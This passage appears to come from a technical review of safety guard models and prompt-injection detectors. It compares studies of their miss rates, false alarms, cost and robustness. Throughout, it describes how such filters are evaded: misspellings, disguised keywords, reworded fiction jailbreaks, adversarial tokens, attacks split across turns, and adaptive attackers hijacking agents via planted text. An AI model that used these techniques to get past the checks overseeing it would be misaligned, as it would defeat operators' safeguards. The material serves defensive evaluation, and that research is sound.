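The two studies differ widely on how well Prompt Guard 2 catches attacks. It caught 36.9% of the attacks in the PIDS-Bench test set, while Liu found that it caught 69.4% of those in AgentDojo and 57.9% of those in τ-bench, with the threshold set to block 1% of harmless texts. AgentDojo's attacks are explicit instructions to the model, close to what Meta built the filter to detect. On BIPIA, where the attacks are often less explicit, it caught only 10.4%. The results therefore seem to differ mainly because the studies count different things as attacks.

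Akinrele and Gowda saw the same instability with a much smaller training set of 694 prompts. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless texts. A fine-tuned DeBERTa scored 0.93 on familiar data and between 0.64 and 0.75 on three unfamiliar test sets. On the set that combined attacks with the harmless sentences from NotInject, it scored 0.73, while a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.81. ProtectAI's detector caught none of the attacks in that set at a 1% false positive rate.

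Liu found that the detectors that blocked the most harmless outputs in AgentDojo also tended to do so in τ-bench, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). For the share of attacks caught, the correlation was only 0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few detectors. False alarms are also easier to measure before deployment than missed attacks, because the operator needs only a sample of harmless text from the system the filter will guard and someone to check the labels.

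## Do larger guard models hold up better?

Decoder guards are often 10 to 100 times the size of an encoder filter, but in published comparisons the extra size helps only sometimes. The training data, and how much of a conversation the guard is given, often make a bigger difference. Small size seemed a likely cause of some of the failures in the previous sections, because a model with billions of parameters has been trained on far more text than BERT, much of it badly spelled, and so should recognise a harmful request in more forms.

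### Fifteen guards and 100 unsafe prompts

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 decoder models with 1.5 to 9.2 billion parameters. Thirteen are dedicated guards, and the other two are the general language model Mistral 7B with two different sets of instructions. The researchers altered 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones in several ways.

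The researchers tried five kinds of misspelling on each unsafe prompt and counted a miss if any of the five got through, then did the same with six ways of disguising keywords. Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded guard at the time, missed 1% of the unaltered prompts, 20% when they were misspelled and 32% when their keywords were disguised. (The paper's text gives the last figure as 30%, but its results table has 32%.) Much of the increase from misspelling came from giving each prompt five chances to get through, since no single kind of misspelling got more than 13% of the prompts past this guard. The guard also missed 32% of the prompts when the researchers rewrote them by hand as hints and euphemisms.

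Most of the other models did worse. Apart from IBM's four Granite Guardian models, they missed between 24% and 56% with the worst misspelling. Like encoders, decoders split a misspelled word into unfamiliar fragments, and a few billion parameters were evidently not enough to compensate.

The Granite Guardian models missed at most 5% of harmful prompts with the worst kind of misspelling and 7% with the worst kind of disguise. But they flagged 7% to 62% of misspelled safe prompts, depending on the model and the kind of error, while no other model flagged more than 3%. When letters were replaced with similar-looking characters, the Granite models flagged at least 92% of safe prompts. They seem to have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm. Oblakov and colleagues tried to prevent the same shortcut by misspelling harmless training examples too.

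A similar problem appeared with a well-known jailbreak that wraps a request in layers of fiction. The Granite models missed at most 2% of unsafe prompts in this template, but three of the four also flagged at least 92% of safe prompts in it. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template but kept its logic, the four models missed 29%, 51%, 52% and 98% of the unsafe prompts. This looks like memorisation, although the new wording may simply be a stronger attack, because Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate also rose from 15% to 68%. The flagged safe prompts are better evidence that the Granite models were reacting to the template rather than the request inside it.

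A search program used each guard's weights to look for a token that would make the guard pass an unsafe prompt. With one added token, the guards missed 44.5% of the prompts on average, with a range from 8% to 97%. They missed 7% of the unaltered prompts, so the token accounts for about 37 points of this. With four added tokens, the average was 96%. These white-box attacks targeted only the guard, and Bassani and Sanchez point out that getting past a guard doesn't mean the guarded model will answer.

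They also warn against reading too much into the good results. The prompts are all in English and unusually blatant. With only 100 prompts, a measured miss rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%.

### The same guard in two sizes

Guards from different companies differ in training data as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Comparing a small and a large model from the same family is somewhat fairer, and four of the families in this test have both. Each cell gives the share of unsafe prompts that the smaller model missed, then the share that the larger one missed.

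| Family | Unaltered | Worst misspelling | Worst disguise | Hints and euphemisms | One added token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B, 8B) | 3%, 1% | 44%, 20% | 50%, 32% | 34%, 32% | 44%, 54% |
| Granite Guardian 3 (2B, 8B) | 1%, 0% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 3%, 7% | 41%, 32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B, 8B) | 1%, 1% | 1%, 5% | 7%, 4% | 9%, 6% | 8%, 13% |
| ShieldGemma (2B, 9B) | 26%, 28% | 56%, 48% | 64%, 64% | 51%, 49% | 53%, 61% |

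The larger Llama Guard handles altered spelling clearly better than the smaller one. Most other differences between larger and smaller models are small enough to be noise. In three of the four families, the larger model was slightly easier to fool with an added token.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner experiment in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using Pythia, a family of decoder models trained on the same text. They replaced each model's output layer with a classification layer, like the one on an encoder, and fine-tuned every size, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, on the same examples. A white-box attacker then added ten tokens to the end of each text.

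On film reviews, the attack nearly always worked against the smallest model but worked less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a simple task that compares the lengths of two words. Accuracy on unaltered text doesn't explain this pattern, because even the smallest model was 98% accurate on unaltered spam.

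Size helped more once Howe and colleagues added adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each example took more computation to process. They were also more robust when the attacker put the added text slightly before the end of the input, a position not used in training. Small models improved slowly against this version of the attack or stopped improving. No model size was reliably robust to text added at the front.

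Howe and colleagues also found that when a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double its previous computation. This held for every model size they studied. Larger models took more computation to attack, and if that trend continues, the advantage could eventually pass to the defender. But a filter that has to check every message using little computation can't be made much larger.

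### Young's new prompts

Bassani and Sanchez altered existing prompts, whereas Young (2025) wrote 145 new ones for *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The paper compared ten decoder guards on these and on 1,300 prompts from public collections. Most of the new prompts present a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones.

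These accuracies cover harmful and harmless prompts together, but about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard that flags very little will therefore score much lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. This explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's drop from 51.1% to 24.8%, since Young's other figures imply that it caught about 21% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching harmful prompts, falling from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

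Young suggests that the guards may have trained on the public prompts (contamination) but says the results can't prove this. The new prompts also differ in style from the public ones, which could cause a large drop even if no guard had trained on a test prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, results on familiar datasets overstated performance on new ones by 8 to 16 percentage points, even though no classifier had trained on its test examples. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts written in the style of the public ones.

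Some of the new prompts may also have debatable labels. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Many people would be happy for a chatbot to answer that, so a guard that lets it through has not obviously made a mistake, although Young reports high agreement between annotators.

The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for the new set. Qwen3Guard's drop is far larger than that, but several attack categories have only ten prompts each. Young also based the prompts on styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed.

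In two families, the smaller guard had the higher overall accuracy. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% in its 1B version and 48.4% in its 8B version, and ShieldGemma scored 62.4% at 2B and 54.7% at 9B. Young cites this as a reason to consider smaller guards. But the smaller Llama Guard also blocked 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger one, so the larger one would make far fewer mistakes on traffic where attacks are rare. The two versions of ShieldGemma had similar false positive rates, which makes that comparison fairer. However, changing the instructions around the prompt moved the smaller ShieldGemma's accuracy by up to 20.7 points, much more than the difference between the two sizes.

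An encoder has no such instructions to vary. It also can't answer the prompt instead of giving a verdict, as two of the guards Young tested did. Nvidia's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of cases and a version of Granite Guardian in 11.1%, and some of the answers contained the harmful material that the guard was supposed to stop. An operator can discard these answers, but the system still needs a rule for when the guard returns no verdict.

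### Two encoders against Llama Guard 4

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) compared encoders with decoder guards on the same texts. They fine-tuned two sizes of Ettin, a recent encoder similar to ModernBERT, to recognise harmful replies. For training data, they sent nearly 10,000 prompts to 16 language models, using several kinds of attack, and collected 563,216 replies. Seven automatic judges, including Llama Guard 3 and 4, voted on whether each reply was harmful. The test set was 42,899 replies from four language models to prompts from two benchmarks not used in training.

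| | Ettin-150M | Ettin-400M | Llama Guard 4 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies missed | 42.2% | 14.6% | 65.8% |
| Precision | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Share of all replies flagged | 4.8% | 13.4% | 3.5% |
| F1 | 0.547 | 0.449 | 0.385 |

The larger encoder's much lower miss rate probably comes mostly from a more aggressive threshold. It flags nearly three times as many replies, and its false positive rate, calculated from the published figures, is about 10%, compared with about 2% for each of the other two models. It is also slightly less likely to score a random harmful reply above a random harmless one (0.929 against 0.939). The smaller encoder and Llama Guard 4 have similar false positive rates, so comparing their miss rates is more useful. The smaller encoder misses 42% of harmful replies, compared with 66% for Llama Guard 4, which has 80 times as many parameters.

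The labels are a serious problem, though, because Jeon and colleagues scored the replies against labels that the benchmarks' creators had made for the prompts. If a language model refuses a harmful request, its reply is harmless, but under the prompt's label it would count as harmful, and a guard that let it through would be penalised. The reported precision and recall don't quite fit this description either. They imply that only about 5% of the replies counted as harmful, whereas the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench alone should account for about 7%. It's hard to give much weight to the absolute miss rates without knowing how the labels were applied.

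The encoders did much better on a subset of replies where most of the judges agreed, with an F1 of 0.80 to 0.90 depending on the version, while Llama Guard 4 scored 0.50. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels, not the encoder architecture, had limited the encoders' performance. But the high scores are less impressive than they seem, because the encoders had trained on the votes of those same judges, and replies that most judges agree on are likely to be easy.

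General language models with suitable instructions beat both encoders. A judge built on GPT-4o-mini missed 11.2% of harmful replies and had a precision of 0.59. Another, built on the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 0.6% but flagged a quarter of all replies and had a precision of 0.19. Much of the difference between the two judges is probably due to their instructions, including the definition of harm they contain.

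### Attacks spread over several turns

A user can also split a harmful request into several messages that each look innocent. Jeon and colleagues tested this and two other multi-message attacks, one in which the requests gradually become more sensitive and one in which earlier messages set up an innocent-looking context. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each guard missed.

| Attack | Ettin-150M | Ettin-400M | Llama Guard 4 |
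|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 30.5% | 13.2% | 61.8% |
| Innocent-looking context | 39.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| Gradual escalation | 33.2% | 17.6% | 74.8% |
| Request split across turns | 50.6% | 11.6% | 67.1% |

The encoders saw only the last question and the last reply. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the larger encoder is still better at detecting harm spread across a conversation. But the last step of this attack asks the model to combine its earlier answers into one text, so a guard can recognise the assembled material in the final reply without seeing the earlier turns. If an attacker combined the answers outside the chat, there would be no such reply for the guard to detect.

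This limitation comes from what Jeon and colleagues gave the encoders to read, though they call it fundamental to encoders. ModernBERT's input window is long enough for many whole conversations, and a decoder that reads only the last exchange would miss the same evidence.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much the extra context helps. They used the same 26-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma 4, to detect AI agents carrying out harmful tasks that a user had split into steps. With at most 10% false alarms, the model caught 78% of these cases when it was given only the agent's latest message. It caught 94% when it was given the whole conversation but still judged the latest action, and 96% when it judged the purpose of the tasks as a whole.

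The wording of the question mattered as much as the context. When the harmful instruction came from a prompt injection in a tool's output, the version that judged the overall purpose did no better than chance, while the version that judged the agent's latest action, using the same model and conversation, had a 98.5% chance of ranking a random attack above a random harmless case. Because the monitors read the whole conversation, they also often flagged conversations in which the agent had refused to help. The same Gemma 4 model wrote much of the test conversations, including the agent's harmful actions, so real ones may be harder to judge.

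*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested two small decoder guards on full transcripts of conversations that become harmful step by step. Both guards separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly when a program had generated them. On conversations with attacks written by people, Llama Guard 3 1B ranked a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one only 69.5% of the time, while the smaller Qwen3Guard 0.6B did so 99.7% of the time.

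The human test may be easier than it looks for some guards, because the harmful conversations come from one collection and the harmless ones from another. Mishra and colleagues found a worse flaw of this kind in an existing benchmark, where every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had one, so a program that only counted messages would get a perfect score.

### Speed and cost

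The practical case for encoders is much clearer than the evidence on robustness. Jeon and colleagues ran the three guards on the same machine, which had eight older data-centre GPUs and rented for $22.03 an hour. The last column gives the cost, calculated from each guard's best speed.

| | Typical wait, one at a time | Best speed, conversations per second | Cost per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
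| Ettin-150M | 16 ms | 245 | about $25 |
| Ettin-400M | 20 ms | 101 | about $60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 917 ms | 1.3 | about $4,700 |

Llama Guard 4 could probably run much faster than it did here. Processing several conversations together normally speeds up a decoder considerably, but here it barely helped, which suggests the setup was poorly tuned. Even if it ran ten times faster, it would still cost several times as much as the larger encoder. The encoders can also run on an ordinary processor that costs $0.25 an hour.

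Jeon and colleagues recommend using an encoder first and sending only difficult cases to a larger model. If Ettin-400M checks everything and Llama Guard 4 checks only the 13.4% of replies that the encoder flags, the cost falls to about $690 per million. The second check can remove some false alarms, but it can't recover harmful replies that the encoder missed, so the arrangement never catches more harm than the encoder alone. To catch more with the larger model, an operator would have to lower the encoder's threshold and pay for more second checks.

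### Does writing out the reasoning help?

Some decoder guards generate several sentences of reasoning before their verdict, which makes them slower still. Na compared one of these guards, GuardReasoner, with LeanGuard, a fine-tuned ModernBERT with 395 million parameters. Both were trained on the same 127,465 examples, but LeanGuard used only the labels, while GuardReasoner also used written reasoning. Across three moderation tasks, LeanGuard scored an average F1 of 82.9, compared with 82.1 for the 1B version of GuardReasoner and 82.5 for the 3B version.

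These models differ in age and pre-training as well as architecture, so Na doesn't claim that the comparison proves encoders are better. To isolate the effect of the written reasoning, Na then trained the same 1B Llama model with and without it, and got an F1 of 81.4 both times. Regenerating GuardReasoner's reasoning with different random choices changed its final verdict on only about 5% of texts, so the verdict seems to be mostly determined before the reasoning is generated.

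Na estimates that an encoder needs about a hundred times less computation than a decoder. This assumes that the decoder reprocesses the whole input for every token it writes. Decoders normally store and reuse that work, so the actual difference in computation is much smaller. The decoder is still slow, because it has to produce a hundred or so tokens one after another.

The difference was much larger at a strict threshold. With 1% of harmless texts blocked, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful ones and GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1%. After GuardReasoner writes its reasoning, it almost always gives its verdict a very high confidence score, even when the verdict is wrong. Its false alarms therefore score as high as real attacks, and no threshold can separate them. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) describes the same effect in other safety classifiers, where reasoning improved accuracy but could reduce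 the share of cases caught at a low false positive rate. LeanGuard itself still missed more than half of the harmful texts, at a false positive rate that many operators would consider too high.

Na also calls LeanGuard robust because it tolerates wrong training labels, as the first section described. Its F1 was still 80.6 with 30% of the labels corrupted, while the F1 of a smaller model, T5, fell almost twice as fast. But Na didn't corrupt the labels for GuardReasoner, so the experiment doesn't show that the encoder tolerates wrong labels better than a reasoning guard.

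These results don't measure robustness to an adversary, because nobody altered a text to get it past LeanGuard. An encoder that does well on public benchmarks can still fail badly elsewhere, as the false alarms in PIDS-Bench showed. A few added tokens might well fool LeanGuard as easily as they fooled the decoders in the European Commission test.

### The same guard with different training

Changing a guard model's training data without changing its size can have a far larger effect than any seen in the size comparisons. *BraveGuard* (2026) trained Qwen3Guard-8B further on records of AI agents at work. On a separate benchmark of such records, the original guard caught 10.8% of the unsafe ones and the retrained guard caught 95.2%. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 86.4%. These figures imply that the retrained guard flagged more than a fifth of the safe records, while the original flagged almost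 none, so part of the gain came from flagging more records overall. In another comparison, a version with half as many parameters came within four points of the larger one on every measure.

The original guard failed because it had learned to judge chat messages, and a record of an agent's actions looks quite different. Greater general ability can also help with unfamiliar material. *StepGuard* (2026) tested guards on three benchmarks of agent records, where Qwen3Guard-8B averaged 54.7% accuracy and Llama Guard 3 8B averaged 46.5%. GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI not trained as a guard, reached 83.0%. It is presumably much larger than the guards but has also had much broader training, so even this result can't be attributed to size alone.

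An operator choosing a filter can therefore use the number of parameters to estimate cost, but it is a poor guide to robustness. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn a defence, but someone still has to supply the right ones. The choice between encoder and decoder affects speed, how easily the operator can change the policy, and whether the guard can answer the prompt instead of classifying it. Neither type has reliably stopped an attacker who can use the guard's weights to search for weaknesses.

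## AutoDojo: the same detector in front of different models

An attack succeeds only if the text gets past the filter and the guarded model then acts on it. The same filter can therefore leave one system almost safe and another highly vulnerable.

### How two failures combine

The probability that an attack succeeds is

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{pass}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{pass})$$

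where $P(\text{pass})$ is the probability that the filter lets the text through, and $P(\text{act} \mid \text{pass})$ is the probability that the guarded model then does what the attacker wants.

Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks, and the model acts on 10% of attacks when tested without a filter. If these failures are independent, the model also acts on 10% of the attacks that the filter misses, so 1% of all attacks succeed. If both fail on the same texts, 10% succeed, and the filter is useless even though it blocks 90% of attacks, because the model would have ignored those anyway. If they fail on completely different texts, no attacks succeed. From the two miss rates alone, an operator can conclude only that between 0 and 10% of attacks succeed.

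The jailbreaks with broken-up words, described earlier, tended towards the harmless end of that range, because breaking up the words helped them get past the filter but also made the model less likely to act on them.

Even a 1% success rate isn't safe against an attacker who can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. But real attempts are rarely independent. For example, if a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending blocked text won't get it through.

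### Ten defences and an attacker that adapts

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, put the same defences in front of several models and measured how often attacks succeeded. Their main tests use three sets of tasks from AgentDojo, covering banking, travel and workplace chat. A user asks an AI agent to do something, such as pay a bill, and the agent reads documents or messages along the way. The attacker has planted text in one of them. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, for example by sending money to the wrong account. The 57 user requests and 21 attacker goals combine into 389 cases.

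Three of the ten defences are fine-tuned encoders: PIGuard, ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2. Ma and colleagues split everything the agent reads into sentences, score each one with the encoder, delete those it flags, and let the agent continue with the rest. A fourth filter, DataFilter, is a fine-tuned language model that rewrites the text without the injection. Two other defences warn the agent about untrusted text, and the remaining four restrict what the agent can do.

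The static test uses one hand-written attack that comes with AgentDojo. In the adaptive test, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro revises the planted text over six rounds. After each round it receives only the number of user requests the text hijacked, and it isn't told which defence is running. The same text has to work on different requests, since a real attacker can't know what the user will ask.

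In the table, each cell gives the success rate of the static attack, then that of the adaptive one.

| Guarded model | No defence | PIGuard | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6%, 52.4% | 0.0%, 28.0% | 7.2%, 15.4% | 54.2%, 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4%, 34.7% | 0.0%, 4.6% | 4.6%, 6.4% | 41.9%, 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6%, 16.5% | 0.0%, 10.5% | 4.6%, 7.2% | 21.3%, 16.5% |
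| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9%, 8.7% | 0.0%, 5.1% | 3.1%, 2.8% | 3.6%, 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3%, 1.8% | 0.0%, 0.8% | 2.8%, 1.3% | 0.0%, 1.0% |

PIGuard stopped the static attack every time, in front of every model. Zero successes in 389 cases would normally imply a true success rate below 1%, but that estimate applies only to this particular attack. An adaptive attack succeeded 28.0% of the time with PIGuard in front of GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard did better than ProtectAI v2 on the static test but much worse on the adaptive test with GPT-4o-mini.

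The filters made little difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 (bottom row) because nearly every static attack failed against it even without one. Any defence tested in front of it would therefore have looked excellent. Prompt Guard 2 also made little difference in front of any of the models that were easy to hijack.

The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the static one because Ma and colleagues required it to produce a new text even when the old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever worked, so the higher number in each cell is the safer estimate. Even that is a lower bound, since more rounds can raise it. With PIGuard in front of GPT-4o-mini, doubling the rounds to 12 raised the success rate from 28.0% to 30.8%. The best of four earlier adaptive methods reached only 18.1% with the same number of tries, so testing with that method would have made PIGuard look considerably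 stronger.

### Why GPT-4o-mini did so much worse than Gemini

PIGuard cut the adaptive attack's success rate by about half on GPT-4o-mini and by 87% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. As a result, the attack worked six times as often on GPT-4o-mini as on Gemini, up from about one and a half times as often without a filter. The unequal cuts mean that PIGuard passed a different share of attacks in the two cases, or that whether it missed an attack was related to whether the attack worked on the model, or both.

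PIGuard flags text that resembles an instruction, so the injections that get through tend to read like ordinary data. GPT-4o-mini may act on such text more readily than Gemini, which may mostly need a plain command. But the attacker also prepared different texts for each model, so the share that passed PIGuard may have differed too. The success rate combines both factors, so it doesn't show which one differed between the models.

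Nearly all the gap comes from the banking tasks, where the attack succeeded 56.3% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 1.4% on Gemini. On the other two task sets combined, the rates work out to about 11% and 7%. The banking set has only nine attacker goals, and one effective injection can succeed on many requests, so a few injections may account for most of the difference.

Ma and colleagues repeated the test on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with 560 cases in shopping, coding and everyday errands. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard and hijacked GPT-4o-mini in 14.8% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 13.4%. The guarded model matters, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini are far apart in every column of the table. But Gemini behind PIGuard won't necessarily be six times as safe as GPT-4o-mini on a new task.

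The attack's success also depends on the user's request. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to the documents the agent reads. With GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user spelled out everything, 31.1% where some detail came from a document, and 54.2% where the user told the agent to do whatever the document asked. They point out that in the last category an injection doesn't have to look like an instruction to the agent. That can't fully explain the pattern, because it also appeared without a filter, at 32.3%, 60.5% and 79.2%. The last category also has only 24 cases, built on four requests.

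### When knowing the filter's scores didn't help

In one variation, Ma and colleagues told the attacking model why each attempt had failed and how PIGuard had scored it. The attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They explain that the attacking model focused on getting past the filter and wrote texts that the agent was less likely to obey.

In a made-up example, half of the texts pass the filter and the agent acts on 56% of those, so the attack succeeds 28% of the time. The attacker then rewrites the texts so that 80% pass, but the agent acts on only 29% of those, and the success rate drops to about 23%. Someone who measured only how often the filter failed would think the attacker had become much more dangerous.

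The drop should reassure a defender only slightly. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the drop reflects a weakness in how this attacker used the scores. A better attacking model might find texts that do well on both counts.

### Half the tasks left unfinished

PIGuard and ProtectAI v2 made the agents complete far fewer tasks. With no attack and no defence, GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7% of the users' tasks, compared with 43.9% behind PIGuard and 47.4% behind ProtectAI v2. For DeepSeek-v4-Flash, completion fell from 89.5% to 45.6% behind PIGuard and 47.4% behind ProtectAI v2. Across the five models, each filter cut completed tasks by between a quarter and a half, because it deleted harmless sentences that the agent needed. On AgentDyn, both models completed only 1.7% of their tasks behind ProtectAI v2.

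Part of the protection may come from the same deletions. A filter that removes much of what an agent reads will remove some injections by accident, and an agent that can't finish the user's task may also be unable to carry out the attacker's instructions.

The pattern also holds for a stronger model. DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of its tasks without a defence and 54.4% behind PIGuard. The static attack never got through PIGuard, but the adaptive attack succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the static attack did with no filter.

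The defences that restrict actions lower $P(\text{act} \mid \text{pass})$ directly, without having to detect an injection. ROPE, for example, blocks an action if a sensitive detail, such as an account number, came from an untrusted document instead of the user. With GPT-4o-mini, it held the adaptive attack's success rate to 4.4% while the agent still completed 59.6% of its tasks. Ma also led the development of ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. CaMeL, a stricter system that plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone, stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini but reduced task completion to 26.3%.

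### Two more comparisons of static and adaptive attacks

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that PIGuard did even worse. They used smaller open models as agents and averaged the results of five static and six adaptive attacks.

| Guarded model | Static, no defence | Static, PIGuard | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, PIGuard |
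|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% | 3.3% | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 2.5% | 14.2% | 18.8% |

The jump from static to adaptive attacks looks worse than it is because the two tests used different cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but could run the adaptive ones on only 40, and they chose those 40 because the undefended agent was already vulnerable in them. The two adaptive columns use the same 40 cases, and there PIGuard gave no measurable protection. It did slightly worse than no defence, probably by chance, since each attack is a search that can go differently every time.

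On Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack got past PIGuard 5.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack got past it 50.0% of the time. Two other defences with low success rates for static attacks did better against adaptive attacks. The most successful adaptive attack worked 30% of the time against MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request to see whether it still takes the same actions, and 25% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions.

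He et al. blame the reliance on attacker-controlled text. An attacker can reword an injection indefinitely but can't change what the user asked for, so their defence trains the agent to check, before each action, that the action follows from the user's request. On Qwen3-4B, no adaptive attack succeeded in more than 3 of 40 cases (7.5%), and the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. Because the test was small and run by the defence's developers, the true success rate of attacks could be much higher.

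Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, mostly tested simpler applications, in which a language model answers a question about a document or summarises it. With Qwen3-4B as the guarded model, they report these average success rates:

| Attack | No defence | PIGuard | Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 72% | 22% | 25% |
| Injected task with nothing added | 56% | 27% | 30% |
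| Adaptive | 99% | 79% | 92% |

PIArena's 79% is not comparable with AutoDojo's 28.0%. In PIArena, the attacker tries at least ten rewrites of each injection, keeps revising them if they fail, and scores a success as soon as one works. If ten independent attempts each had a 15% chance of working, at least one would work about 80% of the time. AutoDojo reports how often the single best text works across many requests. A high rate in PIArena means that a persistent attacker usually gets through eventually, but it is weaker evidence that any one attempt is likely to work.

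### The same fixed attack in front of another model

With a fixed attack, an operator can at least estimate the effect of changing models. Geng and colleagues tried the plain injected task on ten models without a filter, using short question-answering texts. It succeeded 86% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 70% on GPT-5 and 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Larger models were not always more resistant, since Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did no better than Qwen3-4B.

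PIGuard reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B from 86% to 15%. If its failures are independent of the model's, it lets through about 17% of these attacks. It would let through the same texts in front of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about 5% of attacks would succeed. That rate would rise to about 17% if Claude followed every text that got through. These estimates would not apply to an adaptive attacker, who would write new texts for the new model.

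Some attacks contain no instruction for an injection detector to find. Geng and colleagues also tested one that planted false information to lead the model to a wrong answer. It worked 81% of the time with or without PIGuard. To catch this attack, a filter would have to distinguish true claims from false ones.

### Installing the filter

The studies disagree about PIGuard even when attackers don't adapt to it. Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack never got past it. Geng and colleagues used the same attack on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, and it succeeded 15% of the time. The studies differ even more on how much PIGuard interferes with ordinary tasks. In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B completed 63.9% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with PIGuard and 61.9% without it, so the filter doesn't seem to have reduced task completion.

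How each team installed the filter may explain much of this. Ma and colleagues scored every sentence separately, which gives the filter many chances both to catch an injection and to delete harmless text. They also left out AgentDojo's office tasks, which have the longest documents, because the agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

Long documents seem to be a problem for PIGuard. When Geng and colleagues hid an injection in a short text, the fixed template succeeded 97% of the time without a filter and never with PIGuard. In long government reports, it succeeded 89% of the time without a filter and 72% with PIGuard. PIGuard may have read only part of each report, or a few injected sentences may have barely changed the score of so long a text. Checking the report in pieces would help with both problems but cause more false alarms.

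### Adding more filters

An obvious way to catch more attacks is to add another filter. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) calculate the effect with invented rates in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In their example, a model refuses 60% of direct injections, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. If all three fail independently, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of injections succeed.

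An added filter helps only if it reads the text that contains the attack. In the same example, adding an input filter that reads only the user's message lowers the success rate of injections hidden in documents from 80% to 76%. The two filters together block 4.9% of harmless requests.

Darapaneni and colleagues warn that real defence layers often fail together. Models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, and two filters that both handle a language poorly will both miss attacks written in it. This is a serious concern for the detectors in this section because PIGuard, ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 are all fine-tuned from DeBERTa-family models and trained to recognise similar attacks. A second such detector may miss most of what the first one missed while adding false alarms of its own.

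Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stacking detectors did not restore protection against adaptive attackers, though they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Layers of different kinds may combine better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three made-up credentials in a chatbot's instructions and had an attacking language model try to extract them, with ten prompts per round. They tried several defences separately, including security rules in the chatbot's instructions, markers around the user's text, and a screen for incoming prompts. Each allowed a near-complete leak within 300 rounds. When they combined these defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks still extracted some information, but none extracted a credential. This was a single run against one model,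 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### An exact check for known secrets

One defence in this experiment used a few lines of ordinary code to block any reply containing part of the chatbot's instructions, including credentials. Deep and colleagues ran it on its own three times, with 5,000 attacks each time, and counted no leaks. The screen for incoming prompts, which combined fixed patterns with a classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had lasted 39 rounds before it failed.

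Checking outputs is a much easier task than screening incoming prompts, because a prompt screen must catch unlimited ways of asking for a secret. The output check only compares each reply with a short list of known strings. It has no learned weights to fool, and it works the same way however the attacker persuaded the chatbot. It finds any credential that appears in the reply exactly as it does on the list.

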